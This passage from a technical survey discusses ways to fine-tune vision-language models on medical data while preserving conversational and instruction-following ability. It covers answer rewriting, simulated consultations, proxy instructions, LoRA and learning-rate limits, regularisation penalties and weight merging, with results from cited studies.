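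Jing and colleagues measured the mismatch between the data and the language model with perplexity, $e^{L/T}$, where $L$ is the supervised loss on an answer and $T$ is the number of tokens in it. They kept the model frozen so that its style could not adapt to the data. Rewriting lowered the perplexity from 3.41 to 3.30 for LLaVA-7B and from 4.21 to 3.93 for QwenVL. The typical probability of a reference token, which is one divided by the perplexity, rose from 29% to 30% for LLaVA-7B and from 24% to 25% for QwenVL, so most of the mismatch remained.

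The effect on text-only conversation was also small. GPT-4 judged the replies. MT-Bench scores are out of ten, and AlpacaEval results are win rates in percent.

| General vision-language model | MT-Bench, original → rewritten answers | AlpacaEval, original → rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 5.98 → 6.04 | 5.19 → 5.28 |
| QwenVL | 4.89 → 5.01 | 2.99 → 3.16 |

All four changes are improvements, but they are small enough that variation in GPT-4's grading could explain some of them. Jing and colleagues averaged two rounds of MT-Bench grading to reduce this variation. They did not report the language models' scores before visual training, so it is unclear how much of the loss the rewriting prevented.

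Results on open-ended questions about images are more convincing. On LLaVA-in-the-Wild, a small set of such questions, LLaVA-7B's score rose from 63.4 to 67.5. Training it instead on answers rewritten by QwenVL's language model raised the score only to 63.8. Evidently the answers had to match the style of the model being trained, and editing by a capable model was not enough.

Including conversations in the training data mattered more than their style. When the team removed them and kept the number of training steps the same, LLaVA-7B's score on these questions fell from 63.4 to 50.0, although it did about as well as before on short-answer questions. A developer with only yes-or-no medical questions should create open-ended ones before worrying about their wording.

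In another variant, the team told the model to rewrite every answer in plain English, as if for children. Perplexity rose slightly above that of the original data, and the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score fell to 62.5. A medical assistant needs plain language for patients, but it is probably better to train it on plain answers to requests for plain language, as RaDialog does, than to simplify every answer.

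The main danger in rewriting medical data is changing a fact. The review step caught, for example, rewrites that had turned two female skiers into males and green street signs into red ones. Changing "right" to "left" in the invented report would be just as easy and far more serious. The review rejected less than 1% of the rewritten answers, but it may have missed other errors because the same model wrote and reviewed them. For medical data, a separate program could check that sides, negations, measurements and diagnoses are the same in both versions.

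The computation required is substantial but manageable. For LLaVA-7B, rewriting and review each took about ten hours on eight processors, as long as training.

### Combining constraints across turns

A model that follows single instructions can still fail when several apply at once, or when one from an earlier turn still applies. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) describes how ByteDance's medical AI group tried to cover such cases in the training data for its vision-language model. The team collected medical tasks from public sources, had language models expand them, and reduced them to "atomic" instructions, each with a single requirement. It then sampled combinations of instructions that don't conflict and built single-turn and multi-turn examples from them.

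For the invented report, the atomic instructions might be to write for the patient, use at most two sentences, name the side of every finding, and answer in JSON. The first three can be combined. JSON conflicts with the two-sentence limit, so the sampling would exclude that pair. In a multi-turn example, the user could set the two-sentence limit in the first message and ask about the heart in the third. The reference answer would still have to be at most two sentences long.

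Making sure the reference answer follows every instruction is harder. If a language model writes the answer after the instructions, it may miss one, and training on that example teaches the fine-tuned model to ignore instructions. The ByteDance team therefore also worked in reverse, starting from a high-quality answer in a clinician's style and inferring which instructions it would satisfy. For example, given the answer "Right lower lobe pneumonia with a small effusion, no pneumothorax", a language model could infer a request for a one-line handover note that states the side and mentions any pneumothorax. Some training examples also include reasoning that checks each instruction before the answer.

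The finished model scored 63.8 on MedMTbench, a medical instruction benchmark, compared with 51.3 for GPT-5.2. On MulDimIF, which tests many simultaneous constraints, the two scored nearly the same, at 78.7 and 78.6. On MultiChallenge, a general test of multi-turn conversation, the medical model scored 61.9, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 60.0 but behind Gemini 3.0 Pro at 66.8. These are good results for a medical model, but they don't show how much the combined instructions contributed, because the model also went through reinforcement learning and several other kinds of training. They also don't show whether the model gained or lost conversational ability overall, because the comparison leaves out the Seed model it was built from.

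### Simulated consultations

Many medical datasets contain only images and diagnoses, with no reports. *PatientVLM Meets DocVLM* (Lokesh, Penamakuri et al., 2026) turns these labels into conversations between two vision-language models. The "doctor" model receives the image, the conversation so far and a list of possible diagnoses, and asks one question at a time. The "patient" model receives the image, the question and the true diagnosis. It answers in the first person, in at most 15 words, and must not name the diagnosis. Each image ends up with a dialogue of eight exchanges in addition to its label.

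If the invented case were labelled only "pneumonia", the doctor model might generate the question "How long have you had the cough?" and the patient model the reply "It began three days ago, with a fever." Clinicians who reviewed 210 such dialogues judged 96.9% of the exchanges clinically relevant. They rated the dialogues 3.9 out of 5 for realism on average and found none in which the patient model's replies revealed the diagnosis outright.

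The team then fine-tuned the doctor model to name the diagnosis from the image and the dialogue. The average F1 score across four models and four image collections was 11.5 points higher than after training on images alone. In one series of tests on skin images, the F1 score rose from 63.5 with two exchanges to 81.9 with eight.

Some of this gain may come from hints in the patient's answers. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B distinguished pneumonia from normal chest X-rays with 39.4% accuracy when given only the image, and with 94.6% when also given the dialogue. The second figure is higher than the 85.6% it reached after fine-tuning on images alone. The patient model had the true diagnosis and could report symptoms that fitted it, whereas real patients do not know their diagnosis and often give vague or misleading answers.

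For conversational ability, the more serious limitation is that the training loss covers only the tokens of the diagnosis. The doctor's questions are part of the input, so the model is not trained to ask them. The prompt also instructs the model to output only the diagnosis. In the invented case, the dialogue has eight exchanges, but the model is trained to produce only one word, "Pneumonia". This may teach the model to use earlier turns when it makes a diagnosis, but the answers are as narrow as those in a set of yes-or-no questions. Lokesh and colleagues measured diagnostic accuracy and did not test whether the fine-tuned model still asks good questions.

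A developer could also include the doctor's questions from the same dialogues in the loss. This would train the model to ask for missing information, and the questions already match its style because the original chat model wrote them. They would need editing first, since Lokesh and colleagues found some too technical for patients.

### Training without written instructions

All of these methods need new text written by a clinician, which is slow, or by a language model, which can make mistakes. *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 3,515 questions about 315 images that took 15 clinical trainees about 60 hours, and a test in which GPT-4 failed on 35% of clinicians' instructions about health records. Its alternative is to train a model directly on images and existing descriptions.

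The obvious way to do this is to put one instruction, such as "Describe this medical scan", in front of every description. Kang and colleagues identify two ways the resulting model can fail. In "image-dependence", the model produces the same fixed-format description whatever the user asks. If the user asked whether the woman in the invented case needs another X-ray after treatment, the model would output "Consolidation in the right lower lobe. Blunting of the right costophrenic angle." In "instruction-dependence", the model uses what it learned from the descriptions only when it is given the training instruction. It would include the effusion when asked to describe the scan, but when asked whether there is fluid around the lung, it might generate a fluent sentence saying there is none.

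They attribute both failures to a mismatch between instruction and answer. A chat model asked to describe an image would naturally begin with "The image shows". The reference answer is a terse report, so training pushes the model away from how it usually follows that instruction.

The remedy is a "proxy instruction" $t$, a series of eight learned vectors that replaces the written instruction during training. Each vector has the same length as a word's vector but need not correspond to any word. Training adjusts $t$ until the clipped report is a natural answer to it. After training, the developer discards $t$ and users type ordinary questions. This resembles ProMoT, the text-only method that first learns the answer format in a soft prompt.

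Kang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a general chat model, in two stages, keeping the language model frozen throughout. They first trained only $t$ for one pass over the data, then trained $t$ and the image encoder (including its projection layers) together for five passes.

The second stage has to avoid two problems. If the proxy instruction learns medical content, that content disappears when the developer discards it. If it stays fixed, it no longer fits the encoder, which keeps changing. The team therefore lets it change slowly. At each step, they compute the ordinary update $t' = t - \eta \nabla_t L$ and move only a small part of the way towards it:

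$$t \leftarrow \beta t + (1-\beta)\,t' = t - (1-\beta)\,\eta\,\nabla_t L$$

With $\beta = 0.999$, the proxy instruction learns at a thousandth of the encoder's rate, so nearly all the medical learning goes into the encoder, which the finished model keeps.

The method also includes "response shuffling", which splits each description at its commas and puts the parts in a new random order every time the sample appears. Reports usually state the findings first and the diagnosis last, so without shuffling a model can learn to predict "pneumonia" from the word "consolidation" without using the image. If the invented report were a list, shuffling would sometimes put "right lower lobe pneumonia" first, where the model could predict it only from the image.

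### Accuracy with and without the proxy instruction

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three image collections: skin photographs, white blood cells and mammograms. The training descriptions were lists of features, such as "plaque, scale, erythema". The test used multiple-choice questions about those features and prescribed how the answer should be worded. A model therefore had to identify the feature and answer in a format it had not seen during fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for different ways of training the same general vision-language model.

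| Training of Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Skin | Blood cells | Mammograms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 39.9 | 34.6 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| One written instruction | 59.4 | 61.7 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| 58 written instructions, chosen at random | 3.1 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| One written instruction, with shuffling | 74.1 | 62.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 |
| Proxy, fixed after the first stage | 63.9 | 65.1 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
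| Proxy, updated at the full rate | 66.4 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Proxy, updated slowly | 69.8 | 68.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Proxy, updated slowly, with shuffling | 75.2 | 65.2 | 68.3 | 69.5 |

The version with 58 instructions did much worse than the original chat model. All of the instructions were requests for a description and had the same kind of answer, so the model could ignore the request in training and still give the right kind of answer. It apparently learned to do so. It scored 3.1% on skin images, well below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it usually listed features without choosing an answer. The experiment supports the conclusion that diversifying the wording of instructions harms instruction following when the answers stay the same. Kang and colleagues conclude more broadly that diversifying instructions harms it. RaDialog and instruction warping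 change the answers as well as the wording.

Without shuffling, the slowly updated proxy scored 6.1 points higher than the single written instruction. With shuffling, the advantage shrank to 1.7 points, and an ordinary written instruction reached 67.8% without the proxy. A developer whose descriptions are lists can therefore get most of the benefit from shuffling alone, which is much simpler than using the proxy. However, shuffling lowered the proxy version's accuracy on blood cells by 3.2 points.

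How well shuffling works also depends on where the text is split. Splitting at spaces instead of commas lowered the proxy version's average accuracy from 69.5% to 64.3%. In the invented report, such a split could separate "no" from "pneumothorax" and reverse the meaning.

The proxy instruction also helped a second general model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, raising its average from 40.2% with a written instruction to 53.1%. Eight vectors worked best among the lengths tested, which ranged from 1 to 32. Training on each of the three collections took four to five hours on one processor.

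The evidence is weaker for real radiology reports. After training on the MIMIC-CXR collection of chest X-rays, the proxy version answered 55.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the original chat model and 40.0% for MedGemma-4B. The comparison does not include a version trained on the same reports with a written instruction, so the benefit of the proxy itself is unknown. Swapping the order of the findings and the impression added only 0.2 points, probably because the two sections repeat much of the same information.

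A few sample conversations suggest that the proxy version kept more than the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. When prompted for a short explanation of an image, it wrote normal sentences that included the right features, while the version trained with a written instruction returned a list of features. As in LLaVA-Med's caption training, freezing the language model was not enough to prevent rigid replies in that version.

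Kang and colleagues limit their claim to medical instructions related to the training data and do not claim to preserve general chat. They argue that fine-tuning mainly affects prompts close to the training data and largely preserves less related abilities. Llama 3.2's replies to prompts without an image cannot have changed, because the language model's weights are the same as before. The argument is less reliable when a developer also trains the language model. For example, most of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' text-only models got much worse at IFEval's non-medical prompts.

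## Limiting how far fine-tuning changes the weights

Instruction-free tuning leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Most medical fine-tuning changes them, but a developer can keep the changes small by training only some parts of the model, training few parameters, using a low learning rate or stopping early. A penalty for moving away from the original chat model has a similar purpose. An advantage of most of these methods is that they need no general data. It is less certain how well they protect conversational ability, because researchers have tested them mainly with short answers.

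### Which parts of the model to train

In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision, a general vision-language model, five skills one after another: identifying birds, counting objects, answering questions about pathology images (PathVQA), reading text in photographs and reading clocks. They trained on each skill's data once, without replay. They also tested the model on eight held-out benchmarks of questions about diagrams, charts, documents, photographs and science.

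Each layer of the language model has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block selects information from other tokens and combines it, using four projection matrices. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The gate and up matrices detect features in the input $x$. The down matrix converts those features into a change in the model's internal state, which affects the choice of the next word. Zhu and colleagues expected that freezing the down matrix would stop training from pushing the model too strongly towards particular words.

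The table shows the results in percentage points, averaged over three orders of the five skills.

| Part of LLaVA-OneVision trained | Gain on each skill just after training | Change on held-out benchmarks after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Image encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Attention projections only | +24.9 | −0.6 |
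| Whole feed-forward blocks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend training either the attention projections alone or the gate and up matrices alone. The gate and up matrices look like the better choice for medicine. When the team trained the original model only on pathology questions, training the attention projections raised its pathology score by 14.4 points, while training the whole language model raised it by 26.8. Held-out scores fell by less than a point in both cases, far less than after training on counting. Training only the attention projections therefore gave up almost half the medical learning to prevent very little forgetting.

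The recipes worked less well on LLaVA-NeXT, another general model, than on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7 points on the held-out benchmarks with attention-only training and 8.7 when the gate and up matrices were trained, compared with 35.9 when the whole language model was trained. The corresponding changes for Qwen2.5-VL were +0.6, −4.6 and −24.6 points.

LLaVA-NeXT also failed badly with its language model frozen. Training its image encoder and projector together on bird images lowered the held-out average from 59.8 to 8.2. The new image tokens must have caused the drop, as in LLaVA-Med's caption training.

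The choice of layers to train also matters. In LLaVA-OneVision, the last five of the 28 layers accounted for most of the change in the model's word probabilities. Training only the first 23 taught the skills about as well as training all 28, and avoided much of the drop that followed training on counting.

### The counting-bias probe

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model had not lost its abilities but had acquired a bias towards the kind of answer it had just practised. To test this, they had the model write captions for 100 images at several points during its training on counting. For every token of a caption, they recorded the highest probability that the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three", and averaged the results:

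$$\text{NTB} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{I \in \mathcal{B}} \frac{1}{|\hat y|}\sum_{j} \max_{v \in C}\, p_\theta(v \mid \hat y_{<j}, I)$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the set of images, $\hat y$ is the caption the model writes for image $I$, and $C$ is the set of number tokens. A caption rarely needs a number, so a high value indicates a bias.

The value rose sharply when the team trained the feed-forward blocks or the whole language model, but stayed near its starting level when they trained only the attention projections. Across training steps and methods, versions with a stronger number bias had lower held-out scores (a rank correlation of −0.84). One model with trained feed-forward blocks captioned an image "There are 2 photos in the photo." It still recognised what was in the pictures but described them as if asked for a count.

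Much of this loss was reversible. When the team trained all parts of the model, the held-out average was 76.5 after the bird task, 62.7 after counting and 73.9 after pathology. In the versions that forgot most, the number bias moved in the opposite direction to this average. The pathology data contained no replay, but its answers were more varied than numbers, which probably reduced the bias. The recovery was incomplete, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that pathology questions introduce a smaller bias of their own. The average fell again, to 65.5, after clock reading, where every answer is a time.

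### LoRA and the number of trained parameters

LoRA limits the number of parameters that training can change. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ is usually small, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The number of trained parameters is $r(d+k)$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, that is $16 \times 8{,}192 = 131{,}072$ parameters, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix.

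The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not the size of the change. A low rank therefore does not protect conversation from the simplest kind of damage. In the earlier toy example, training on one-word answers raised the chance of stopping by the same amount for every prompt. A change in a single direction can do that, so even a LoRA of rank 1 could learn it. In Palit and colleagues' experiment on factual recall, removing one direction from each matrix's update was enough to bring back the old facts, which also suggests that a change in very few directions can do damage.

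LoRA doesn't always forget less than ordinary training. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to the feed-forward blocks, the model's average on the five skills reached 60.8 and its held-out average fell from 76.4 to 72.2. Training the same blocks in full gave 72.0 on the five skills and 72.8 on the held-out tests, so LoRA learned much less and forgot slightly more. LoRA added about half a billion parameters, which implies a rank of roughly 256, and a smaller rank might have done less harm. But training the attention projections, which have more trainable parameters (0.82 billion), barely affected the held-out scores.

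The size of the updates seems to matter more than the number of parameters. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, to classify financial headlines. They did 432 training runs at rank 32, and only five settings beat the untuned model on every test, including IFEval, the test of verifiable constraints. All five had a small effective step size, $\alpha\eta/r$, where $\alpha$ is the LoRA scaling factor, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $r$ is the rank. For example, $\alpha = 8$ and $\eta = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ give a step size of $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$.

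These five settings kept IFEval scores between 84.3 and 84.8, compared with 84.3 for the untuned model, and raised accuracy on the headlines from 77.3% to between 80.0% and 80.7%. The other settings may not have done serious damage, because a model could narrowly miss the required score by chance even if its true score had not changed. Even so, the result supports tuning $\alpha$ and the learning rate together and checking instruction following for each setting.

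Even instruction tuning does not guarantee that a model with a LoRA adapter will follow instructions better. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) tested text-only LoRA adapters and found no overall improvement on IFEval after instruction tuning. Compliance with format constraints fell by 20 percentage points, although the samples for individual constraints were small.

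### Learning rate and length of training

In *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that simple limits on weight updates prevent most forgetting in vision-language models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general-purpose model, to classify photographs from ImageNet. Every training prompt asked for the image's class and offered four lettered options. They then tested the model with familiar and unfamiliar images and questions.

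| | Familiar kinds of image | Unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Same question as in training | New ImageNet photographs | Flowers, car models and other objects |
| New questions | Facts about the object shown, such as an animal's habitat | General benchmarks with many kinds of image |

The next table shows how scores on unfamiliar images changed from the original model's, in percentage points. The original model scored 80.1% on the trained task.

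| Part trained and learning rate | Accuracy on trained task, % | Same question, unfamiliar images | New questions, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, $10^{-5}$ | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, $10^{-6}$ | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model with LoRA, $10^{-4}$ | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Image encoder, $10^{-5}$ | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Image encoder, $10^{-6}$ | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
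| Projector, $10^{-5}$ | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Projector, $10^{-6}$ | 86.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

(The paper labels the third column as new questions on familiar images, but the numbers match its separate results for the same question on unfamiliar ones.)

Lowering the language model's learning rate tenfold removed nearly all of this forgetting and reduced the score on the trained task by only 0.2 points. On specialised images, training at the low rate raised accuracy from 18.2% to 84.3% for white blood cells and from 25.6% to 51.3% for surgical instruments, while the average on the general benchmarks fell by less than a point. After training on open pathology questions, the score on one general benchmark fell by 3.4 points and on another by 1.0.

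Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision's language model at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which lies between the two rates in the table. A lower rate might have prevented some of the forgetting they observed without freezing any part of the language model.

The learning rate and the number of steps together limit how far the weights can move, so a low rate offers less protection in a very long run. With AdamW, the optimizer that Li and colleagues used, one step usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate. If all 80,000 steps pushed a weight in the same direction at the full rate, it would move by about 0.8 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 0.08 at $10^{-6}$. Real changes are much smaller, because steps partly cancel and the rate declines during training.

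Developers often decide when to stop training by watching the loss on medical data. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), which tested LLaVA-Med among other models, allowed up to ten passes over each dataset and stopped training when the loss on held-out answers stopped improving. Stopping at that point prevents the model from memorising the training set, but a model can get worse at conversation while its medical loss is still falling. A developer should therefore save several versions during training, test each on both conversation and medicine, and prefer the earliest one with adequate medical skill.

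### Familiar images with new questions

Low learning rates and LoRA did not stop Li and colleagues' model from losing accuracy when it had to answer new questions about familiar kinds of images. Even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, its accuracy on facts about ImageNet objects fell from 53.4% to 43.0%.

To find out why, the team replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object. A question about where the animal in a photograph lives, for example, would now list the animal's name among the habitats. This lowered the original model's accuracy from 53.3% to 42.1% and the fine-tuned model's from 43.0% to 5.6%, well below the 25% or so expected from random guessing. The fine-tuned model was usually choosing the name, as it had in training, whatever the question asked.

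In clinical conversations, a model trained on chest X-rays will mostly receive more chest X-rays, but doctors and patients will ask about them in ways the training data did not include. Suppose a model has been trained only to name the main finding. If a user shows it the X-ray of a woman with a fever and a cough and asks what she should be told before she goes home, the model may output only "Pneumonia". General benchmarks with photographs and charts would not reveal this problem, because their images look nothing like the training data.

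Mixing in other tasks largely solved the problem in this experiment. Li and colleagues replaced half of the training examples with general data and compared three sources. Classifying flowers helped only slightly, since it used the same kind of question as ImageNet. Questions about text in images helped more, and LLaVA's varied instruction data helped most. When LLaVA's data made up half the mix, accuracy on the trained task was within about a point of the accuracy from training on ImageNet alone. Raising the share to 70% brought no further benefit. The added data did not need to contain familiar kinds of image. A low learning rate therefore cannot replace varied instructions, whether they come from replay or from rewritten medical data.

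### Learning one medical task after another

A hospital may have to update a model after losing access to the earlier training data, for instance because of privacy rules. The same group studied this situation in *Replay-free Sequential Fine-tuning of Medical VLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on pathology questions, surgical instruments, blood cells and finally radiology captions, without replaying data from earlier tasks. One version used a new LoRA for each task and merged it into the weights before starting the next. The other trained all the weights of the language model and projector.

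| Accuracy, % | Original model | LoRA, just after the task → at the end | All weights, just after the task → at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | 36.0 | 68.9 → 53.6 | 61.2 → 54.5 |
| Surgical instruments | 31.5 | 53.4 → 47.1 | 58.0 → 57.5 |
| Blood cells | 5.0 | 84.3 → 75.6 | 82.1 → 80.3 |

Both versions finished far above the original model, but both forgot some of what they had learned. LoRA learned more pathology at first but then lost 15.3 points, while the version that trained all the weights lost 6.6. The last task caused a large share of these losses, perhaps partly because it was the only one that required captions instead of a choice among options. The team tried only one order of tasks in this experiment, so they cannot separate the effect of the new format from the effect of the task's position.

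The details of LoRA training can matter a lot. After a second sequence, which covered five fields from satellite images to finance, an earlier team's LoRA scored 25.8% on pathology questions, below the original model's 28.3%. Li and colleagues' version scored 59.0%.

### Penalties for moving away from the original model

A developer can also let all the weights change but charge a price for doing so. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it expensive to change the weights that matter most for earlier abilities:

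$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{med}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$\theta_{0,i}$ is the original value of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $F_i$ measures how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's old answers. If the gradient of the medical loss with respect to a weight has constant magnitude $g$, the weight settles at a distance of $g/(\lambda F_i)$ from its original value. With the same gradient, a weight whose $F_i$ is a hundred times larger therefore moves a hundredth as far.

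The importance values depend on the examples used to compute them. If a developer uses short questions about photographs, the penalty may not protect the weights needed for long dialogues. It would be better to use the original chat model's answers to varied prompts. The method also treats each weight separately, although many small changes can combine into a large effect.

A KL penalty restricts the model's outputs instead of its weights. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, give the usual form:

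$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{med}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x))\big], \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every possible output the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. In the toy example, training raised the chance of stopping after a word from 5% to 74%. The divergence for that one decision is

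$$0.74\log\frac{0.74}{0.05} + 0.26\log\frac{0.26}{0.95} \approx 1.66$$

The same change lowers the loss on the end marker by 2.7. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.33, so the change still lowers the total loss (the loss plus the penalty). With $\lambda = 2$, the penalty is 3.3, so the full change would raise the total loss.

A strong penalty can also block medical learning. Wang and colleagues note that the medical loss and the penalty often conflict because both usually apply to the same medical prompts. A developer could instead compute the penalty on general conversation prompts. This requires no reference answers, and it restricts the model on prompts where its behaviour should stay the same.

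Zhu and colleagues used a related penalty, with the two distributions swapped and the model from the previous stage as the reference. It worked well even though they computed it on the new task's data. When they trained the feed-forward blocks, the penalty raised the held-out average after five skills from 72.8 to 75.9 but lowered the average on the skills themselves from 72.0 to 71.0. It also required a second copy of the model in memory and reduced training speed from 1.44 to 0.81 examples per second.

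Wang and colleagues propose a moving target instead of a fixed reference. They fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, then train the original in rounds, each time towards a blend of its current outputs and the copy's. In text-only models, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics or medical calculations reduced general performance by more than 53%, while the moving target kept the reduction below 5%. The method takes about 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The general tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the effect on conversation is unknown.

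### Is forgetting overstated?

Li and colleagues conclude that fears of catastrophic forgetting in vision-language models are often overstated. Their results support this for accuracy on unfamiliar images after small updates. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), which studied text-only clinical models, also found no catastrophic forgetting on general tests in German, and some small gains.

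The claim is much weaker for conversation. In all four of Li and colleagues' image and question combinations, the model had to choose a lettered option, as in training, so a model that had lost the ability to write anything but a single letter could still have scored well. Zhu and colleagues' captions were closer to ordinary replies, and they showed a bias that affected the whole answer. Neither study tested multi-turn dialogue.

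*Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reports that ordinary medical fine-tuning of a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 91.8% to 36.4%, while its general knowledge score fell only from 68.7% to 61.4%. The learning rates tried were at least five times the $10^{-6}$ that worked for Li and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference from their results. But a low rate does not always prevent losses. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics at $10^{-6}$, its average on general tests still fell from 67.4 to 59.2.

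The most relevant counter-evidence is from *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tested instruction following directly. General models followed instructions less well after visual instruction tuning than the chat models they were built from. One of these declines followed training on LLaVA's own instruction data, the kind of general data that solved Li and colleagues' problem. Data that restores accuracy on new questions may therefore still weaken instruction following.

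### Signs of too little training

A model that has barely changed will usually converse as well as the original, so conversation tests cannot show that it has learned too little medicine. It may describe a scan fluently and still miss an effusion. The clearest sign that it has learned too little is a medical score close to the original chat model's on both the training examples and new ones. If the score is low only on new examples, the model has probably memorised its training data.

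In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a text-only LLaMA-2-7B model averaged 31.4% on medical exam questions before training, 33.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.0% after fine-tuning with a KL penalty, so the penalty removed the small benefit of training. Freezing too much of the model can similarly limit the benefit. Zhu and colleagues gained 2.3 points when they trained only the projector.

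To find the cause of a low medical score, a developer can relax one limit at a time, for example by raising the learning rate, weakening the penalty, or training the gate and up matrices as well as the projector. If the score rises and conversational ability does not decline, the earlier limit was too strict. If neither relaxing the limits nor training longer raises the score, the data or the image encoder is a more likely cause than the limits.

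## Merging the medical model with the original chat model

A developer whose medical model already converses badly can merge it with the original chat model, whose weights they still have. Weight merging combines the parameters of the two models without further training, and the merged model is no larger or slower than either one. The method also works on a medical model that someone else trained, provided the weights are public.

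### Three ways to combine the weights

Linear interpolation takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{med}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

The merge coefficient $\alpha$ is the share of the original chat model in the merge. The result is the medical model when $\alpha = 0$ and the original chat model when $\alpha = 1$.

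A second form uses the task vector, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights from which fine-tuning started. If the medical model started from the original chat model, its task vector is $\tau = \theta_{\text{med}} - \theta_{\text{chat}}$, and the average above becomes

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + (1-\alpha)\,\tau$$

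Interpolation shrinks all the weight changes from medical fine-tuning by the same factor. In a model trained with LoRA, the low-rank addition is the task vector, so a developer can merge the models by scaling that addition down.

The calculation differs if the medical model started from a pretrained model that had never learned to converse. *Chat Vector* (2023) subtracts the pretrained weights from those of the chat model and adds the difference to the further-trained model:

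$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{med}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The original method uses $\lambda = 1$, while *EstLLM* (2026), which adapts text-only models to Estonian, includes an adjustable coefficient. Averaging the weights of the same two models would halve both the medical change and the chat change. Adding the whole chat vector keeps both at full size, but it can move the weights further from any model known to work.

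Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves along an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. If $\Omega$ is the angle between the two weight vectors, then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{med}} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, $(1, 0)$ in the original chat model and $(0.6, 0.8)$ after medical fine-tuning. The task vector is $(-0.4, 0.8)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, linear interpolation adds half of it to the original weights and gives $(0.8, 0.4)$. The two models' weight vectors each have length 1, but the merged vector has length 0.89. The angle between the two models' vectors is 53°, so SLERP multiplies each by 0.559 and adds them, which gives $(0.894, 0.447)$, a vector of length 1.

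Real fine-tuned models are usually much closer to their original models. The cosine similarity between MediPhi and its original chat model is 0.9998, an angle of about 1.1°. Halfway between them, the linear average is only about 0.005% shorter than the SLERP result. Merging programs often apply SLERP to each matrix separately, and some matrices may differ more than the models do overall. Still, for a lightly fine-tuned model, the value of $\alpha$ should matter far more than the choice of formula.

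### Why the models must be related

The two models must have the same architecture, so that each weight in one can be averaged with its counterpart in the other. They must also have the same vocabulary, or the same row of the word-vector table could represent different tokens in the two models.

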